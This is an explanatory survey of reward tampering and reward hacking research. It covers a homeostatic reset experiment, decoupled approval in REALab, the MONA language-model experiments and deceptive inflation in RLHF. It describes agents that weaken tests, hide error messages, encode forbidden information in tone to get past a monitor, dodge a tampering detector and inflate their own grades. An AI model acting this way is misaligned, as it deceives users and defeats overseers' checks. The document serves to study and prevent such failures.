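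The agents had to find a key and unlock a door, and then reach a goal (in a task called DoorKey) or pick up a ball (in KeyCorridor). They had three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need h lay between 0 and 1, started at 0.5, and grew by a fixed amount per step. The total drive was

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

and the reward at each step was the reduction in D. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

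(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Since D is never negative, no policy can collect more than D₀ = 3 · 0.5² = 0.75 in this way, with or without discounting. The agents also earned a separate reward for completing the task, close to 1 if they finished quickly.

Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. An agent that tampers but never completes the task can earn at most 0.75. On 200 sampled layouts of each task, an agent that tampered once or twice and completed the task could earn at least 1.46. An optimal agent therefore has a reason to tamper briefly, but not to abandon the task.

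The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. With the reset action available, they solved DoorKey in only two of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, they succeeded in none of 20 runs with the reset action and all 20 without it. In one DoorKey setting, all 20 runs succeeded when the agent received the homeostatic reward and could not tamper with it, compared with 11 of 20 on the task reward alone. With the reset action, only one of 20 succeeded, so a homeostatic reward that the agent could tamper with was worse than none.

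However, the agents still chose almost at random and did not press the reset compulsively. In two of the four DoorKey settings, they pressed it less often than a random policy would. Metoyer suggests that nearly random behaviour keeps the needs low because one action in seven is a reset. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the available 0.75. The agent may then receive so many small rewards for relief that the rare reward for completing the task has little effect on its learning. The experiment did not test this explanation.

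Charging the agent for each reset restored the task, as the results for the same DoorKey setting show.

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the task (of 20) | Median share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer had predicted that only three of the 20 runs would succeed at a cost of 0.1. The experiments did not support nine of the 23 hypotheses recorded in advance, including this one.

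The study covers two small grid tasks and one learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random exploration, which could matter a great deal because the failed agents behave almost randomly. The best policy was calculated after the experiments for an agent that could see the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only part of it. The software also missed some key and door events during training, and the effect on the results is unknown.

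Even so, the experiment shows a gap in arguments based on incentives. A causal influence diagram describes what an optimal agent would gain from tampering, but a real learner can settle into poor behaviour that its reward gives it no incentive to adopt. Penalising resets was easy here because Metoyer had built the tampering action and knew exactly when an agent used it. Designers who can identify tampering that precisely may be able to remove the opportunity for it.

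## Reward models trained on human feedback

Reward modelling is the most widely used form of value learning. People compare outputs of a system, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the system. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the models trained with RLHF or its variants. Reward modelling resembles inverse reinforcement learning but uses stated preferences instead of demonstrations. But the system being trained produces the outputs that people judge, so it can influence the evidence about what they want.

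### From comparisons to a reward

*RLHS* (2025) divides the procedure into three steps. People first give feedback on sequences of events, such as conversations. Developers then fit a reward function to this feedback. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on the reward function.

The second step usually assumes noisy rationality. If two sequences A and B have true returns G(A) and G(B), a person prefers A with probability

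P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (G(A) − G(B)))),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better one. Developers can run this formula backwards. With β = 1, a person who prefers A 88 per cent of the time values it about 2 more than B, and one who prefers it half the time values them equally. Enough comparisons therefore reveal the difference in return between any two sequences. The returns themselves remain uncertain only by a harmless constant. In this ideal case, human feedback determines the right behaviour completely.

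The ideal case requires that people see everything that matters and that the policy leaves their judgements alone. Suppose an assistant installs software for a user, who rates its work. It could hide an error message from her, or change her judgement by flattering her or making her easier to please. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games, which makes her preferences easier to predict and satisfy. An assistant could also alter the file that stores its user's ratings, or exploit the grader, for instance by finding outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

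If developers collect all the human comparisons before they train the policy, the policy cannot influence them, but the reward model keeps whatever errors it has. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites research in which policies trained against a fixed reward model showed the same rise and fall in true reward as best-of-n sampling. Comparisons collected during training can correct the errors, but the outputs being compared come from a policy that has already learned what people rate highly.

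A reward model can also be wrong without any interference. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. A user might prefer an assistant that runs many tests because she believes that tests lead to working software. A reward model could learn from her choices that tests are valuable in themselves, and the assistant would then keep testing software that already works.

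### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) studies how to train neural networks when the agent can interfere with every feedback channel. Its method replaces reward with approval. A supervisor scores each action by how good it is overall, including its later consequences, so the agent only has to choose the highest-scoring action at each step. An agent trained this way gains nothing by preparing to tamper later, but it can still gain by tampering immediately if an action raises the score given to that action.

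To prevent this, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, the taken action, and asks the supervisor about the other, the query action. Training then makes the query action more or less likely according to the supervisor's score. This has much the same effect as asking the supervisor to judge every action before the agent carries it out, but she doesn't have to keep up with the agent. The method is a form of decoupled feedback, which Everitt and colleagues had studied for randomly chosen states.

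Suppose an assistant can either work, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. Let q be the probability that it tampers. The table gives the average score it observes for each action.

| Kind of feedback | Score for working | Score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| About the taken action | 1 | 10 |
| About a separate query action | 1 + 10q | 10q |
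| About a separate query action, if tampering raises only the scores for tampering | 1 | 10q |

With ordinary feedback, tampering scores higher. With decoupled feedback, tampering raises the scores of both actions equally, so working stays ahead by 1. In a policy gradient algorithm, which adjusts the network's parameters θ directly, the expected effect of a corruption c on the update is proportional to

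E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0,

where k is the query action and π(k | s) its probability in state s. The two averages separate because the agent draws the taken and query actions independently. The second average is always 0 because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1.

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every score, whichever action the agent asks about. The last row of the table shows what can happen otherwise, for example if the assistant persuades its supervisor that tampering is a good idea. Tampering then scores higher than working once q exceeds 0.1, so an assistant that already tampers fairly often will learn to tamper more. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method would still work if these actions were rare enough, and in this example it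 does.

They also developed a Q-learning version, which needs an extra correction because the agent asks for feedback more often on the actions it already favours. Without the correction, the algorithm can learn to tamper even though it receives the same kind of feedback. The kind of feedback alone therefore doesn't determine what an algorithm will learn to do.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

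In most simulators, nothing in the simulated world can alter the reward on its way to the agent. Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a three-dimensional simulated world, to remove this protection. It stores the feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. Moving one block distorts the next reading, while moving the other distorts every later reading.

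In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
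| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate presumably reflects accidental collisions. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often. But short-sighted approval, even without decoupling, produced most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning. Agents trained with short-sighted approval alone tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling matters most when opportunities to tamper lie on the route the agent would take anyway.

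The tampering detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering. It stopped 98 per cent of episodes with a standard agent that had not trained against it. Penalising tampering taught an agent that did train against the detector to evade it by alternating between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. That agent tampered without being stopped in 46 per cent of episodes.

The supervisor in these experiments was unusually good because its approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, although the network did not specifically penalise tampering. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never took and imagine their consequences. Training also took roughly 100 million steps for most agents, far more than people could supervise directly. The results show that the method can work with neural networks, but not where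 accurate approval would come from.

### Rewarding each step by its foreseeable value

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied short-sighted training to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets reward hacks that take several steps, none of which would be enough alone. Instead of the expected return, a MONA agent maximises only

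r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects of the task. The agent can still learn to act with a distant goal in mind, but only if the overseer can see how each step helps.

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA can give feedback about the action that the agent actually takes, so it does nothing to prevent a single action from corrupting its own score.

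In the first MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded correct tests without checking whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. Its observed reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model received the same feedback at each step and earned less observed reward, but its code was better. The experimenters had to tell the model to be a bad programmer at the start because it could already solve most of the problems. They believe this affected what it explored and learned.

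In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten version alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the experimenters changed only her nationality to English, it described the same figures with more doubt. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without this information, and became much less accurate when the experimenters switched the nationalities. Switching had little effect on the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

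The monitor may not have caused the hidden code. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still encoded nationality without mentioning it. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third experiment used a grid with two boxes and a camera. Pushing a box into a hole earned a reward of 1, and the camera then ended the episode. An agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push in both and earn the reward twice. Agents that optimised over many steps learned this trick, while a fully short-sighted agent with accurate approval pushed in only one box. With less accurate approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even when the approval was very noisy, some planning horizons were long enough for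 the agent to complete the task but too short for it to learn the trick.

### The cost of approval, and how it can fail

MONA agents can learn only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent would struggle to learn a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which expert players at first took for a mistake. For this reason, they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered detectable and correctable. They argue that it may be worth using despite this limitation once overseers can no longer tell an ingenious strategy from a harmful one.

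The protection also disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made a decision based on the rewritten application, and approval for the rewrite depended on whether that decision was correct. The trained model learned to write in a tone that led the frozen copy to the right answer, even though the copy had no intention of cooperating, and nationality affected the decisions again.

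Using better judges can cause a similar problem. An overseer could use a prediction market to estimate how useful an action will be. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and have no reason to mention that the method was forbidden. The overseer would then approve the action without knowing why it would work.

Other hacks take only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could write code that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. An assistant can also flatter its user in a single message. Designers can divide a task into smaller steps to make each easier to judge, but smaller steps also limit what the agent can learn to do without the overseer's help.

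Heath tried to replace perfect approval in the camera grid with approval learned by a model. Using the published data from the original experiments, he confirmed that ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases, compared with none for MONA with perfect approval. He then trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval score. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with perfect approval.

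That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes its poor performance to insufficient training. An agent that had learned so little would also have had little chance to discover the camera trick, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. This pilot cannot show whether hacking would return with longer training.

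### When people see only part of what happened

In REALab and the camera grid, programs with full information gave approval, but human evaluators often see much less. A chatbot may read web pages that its user never opens, and a programming assistant may produce thousands of lines of logs. Lang and colleagues study what RLHF learns when people judge only what they observe but the algorithm assumes they saw everything.

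When a person sees an observation o, she forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of events s produced it. She then judges the observation by its expected return under that belief,

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s).

The reward model learns G_obs in place of G, so training favours the policy whose results look best.

Their main example is an assistant that installs a driver and then tries to install CUDA, which may fail. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with an error message −3, a failure without one −4, and leaving CUDA alone 0. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the user thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75 per cent chance that it never tried, so she values that log at 0.25 · (−4) + 0.75 · 0 = −1.

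| Policy | Average true return | Average return as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | ½ · 6 + ½ · (−3) = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and suppress errors | ½ · 6 + ½ · (−4) = 1 | ½ · 6 + ½ · (−1) = 2.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to suppress errors. The user could prevent this by being more suspicious, because if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 75 per cent, an empty log would look worse to her than an error message.

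Too much suspicion from the user causes a different problem. In another example, the assistant installs a package that produces no message when the installation succeeds. The assistant can print a long log as proof, but the user would rather not read it. Suppose she values a quiet success at 6, a success with a long log at 5, and a skipped installation at 0. If she sees no output and thinks the assistant is equally likely to have installed the package or skipped it, the expected value to her is 3. The assistant therefore learns to print the log.

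Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the best policy, it looks better and leads people to overestimate results more. It shows overjustification if it is truly worse but leads people to underestimate results less. They prove that one or both must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best, provided that each sequence of events always produces the same observations. The proof uses the identity

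apparent return − true return = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The policy that RLHF favours has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. This difference equals overestimates minus underestimates, so it can be larger only if overestimates grow or underestimates shrink. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the result as a trade in which an inferior policy can look optimal only if evaluation errors make up for its lower true return.

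Neither behaviour requires an intention to deceive. Emmons and colleagues showed that an assistant with the right reward function may hide information to help a person. Here, the assistant hides information because the reward model learned from feedback by someone who could not see the difference.

### Correcting for what people could not see

If designers know how a person interprets her observations, they can account for this when they fit the reward model. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated person in four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF failed in all four, while the corrected method found the best policy in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback still did not determine the answer.

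The CUDA installation example shows how this can happen. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the user considers both cases equally likely when she sees that log, her comparisons determine only the average of their values. Her choices would fit a value of 6 for each case, but they would also fit −94 without suppression and 106 with it. A policy trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors every time, even if the designers had modelled her beliefs perfectly. In the example with the long log, the corrected feedback does determine the return, and small mistakes about the user's beliefs lead to only small mistakes in the inferred return.

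Designers would still have to find out what each person believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a way to avoid writing those beliefs down. When people understand what they see as well as the reward model does, and the only difficulty is that some events are hidden from them, designers could train the reward model on the same partial observations. In standard RLHF, the reward model receives the full record while people see only part of it, so it can learn to reward the hidden command that produced a clean log. A model given only the clean log has to infer what happened, as the user did. It could then learn how she values each possible event and later apply those values to the full record, but only if its inferences resemble hers.

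*RLHS* instead collects feedback after people have seen a simulation of the consequences. A user who learns that her software does not run will no longer reward a clean log. But Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes brings back the incentive for multi-step hacks, as it did in the loan experiment. Seeing more of the outcome helps people notice flattery and hidden failures, but it also rewards the policy for arranging outcomes that look good for the wrong reasons. Which danger matters more depends on whether people are better at judging plans or results.

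### A language model that grades itself

Human feedback is expensive, so developers increasingly let models evaluate their own outputs or those of other models. In the extreme case, a policy grades all of its own outputs. Africa and Ting tested this case with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They used ROUGE, an automatic measure, to score the summaries by their overlap with a reference summary.

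The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was the true score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from the link between grade and reward.

After 500 rounds of training on summaries, the Llama model in the selfgrade condition graded its own summaries at about 0.95, but their true score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grades in the selfgrade condition exceeded true scores by about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades but still solved about 75 per cent of the arithmetic problems, so a model can learn the task and the manipulation together.

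Even in the honest condition, where grades did not affect the reward, grades for summaries were about 0.55 too high. Some of this may reflect a difference in scale, since a good summary can use different words from the reference and receive a low ROUGE score. Making the reward depend on the grade added roughly another 0.37. Separating grades from rewards therefore removed much of the inflation but did not make the grades accurate. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether its developers release it.

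### Do trained networks pursue reward?

The theory of wireheading usually describes an agent that chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce such agents. He calls them reward optimisers and defines them as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing their task to completing it without reward.

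His argument starts from what the reward does in a policy gradient algorithm. The update has the form

change in θ = α · reward · ∇ log π(a | s),

where α is the size of the learning step. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever the network just did. Nothing in this formula requires the network to represent reward or to want it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens the parts of the network that recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers the button, it has no obvious reason to press it. Doing so would reinforce button-pressing, and the robot would then put away less rubbish.

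Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim. Turner also argues that theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy do not apply, because they assume that the agent tries everything. A person who never tries a drug does not become addicted to it, however rewarding it would be.

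Turner later specified that the argument concerns policy gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. AIXI, the ideal agent that Ring and Orseau used, maximises reward by definition. Some practical agents also search explicitly for plans with high predicted reward, so the theory applies more directly to them. One early commenter on the essay agreed that trained policies are probably not purely optimising anything, but doubted that they depart from reward-seeking in the particular ways Turner described.

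Training on varied tasks could also favour reward-seeking. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, reward is one of the few things the tasks have in common, so thinking about reward might help with both. Turner accepts this possibility but adds that other motives could produce the same behaviour. Cohen makes a stronger claim in reply to such critics, which is that an agent facing unfamiliar games must use the score to learn what counts as success. Language models raise a further difficulty because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner argues that reward-seeking could arise when an agent already thinks about reward, acts on the thought, and receives reward for doing so, but his essay left open how pretraining on text would affect this.

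The experiments show that training can reinforce tampering without anyone intending it. The standard agent in REALab learned to move the blocks, and the self-grading models learned to report high grades. But they could have learned a habit of moving blocks or writing high numbers without caring about reward. Even the agent that evaded the tampering detector might have found its method by trial and error. The amount of tampering does not reveal the motive either. Metoyer classified all 80 runs in four settings as tampering because the agents used the reset action far more than agents that gained nothing from it, but the tampering agents' behaviour was still close to random.

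None of these experiments gave a trained agent the choice in Turner's definition, which would be a better test. For example, experimenters could store the reward in a dial instead of the blocks, show the agent how the dial works, and stop training. An agent acting out of habit would keep moving the blocks, while an agent that wanted reward would turn the dial.

If networks only repeat what training has reinforced, designers can do a great deal to prevent tampering by keeping it out of reach during training, or by not reinforcing it when it happens. In the programming experiment, the MONA model also tried multi-step hacks but did not learn them. If networks instead learn to pursue reward itself, an agent that never tampered during training could still start once it found a new way to do so.
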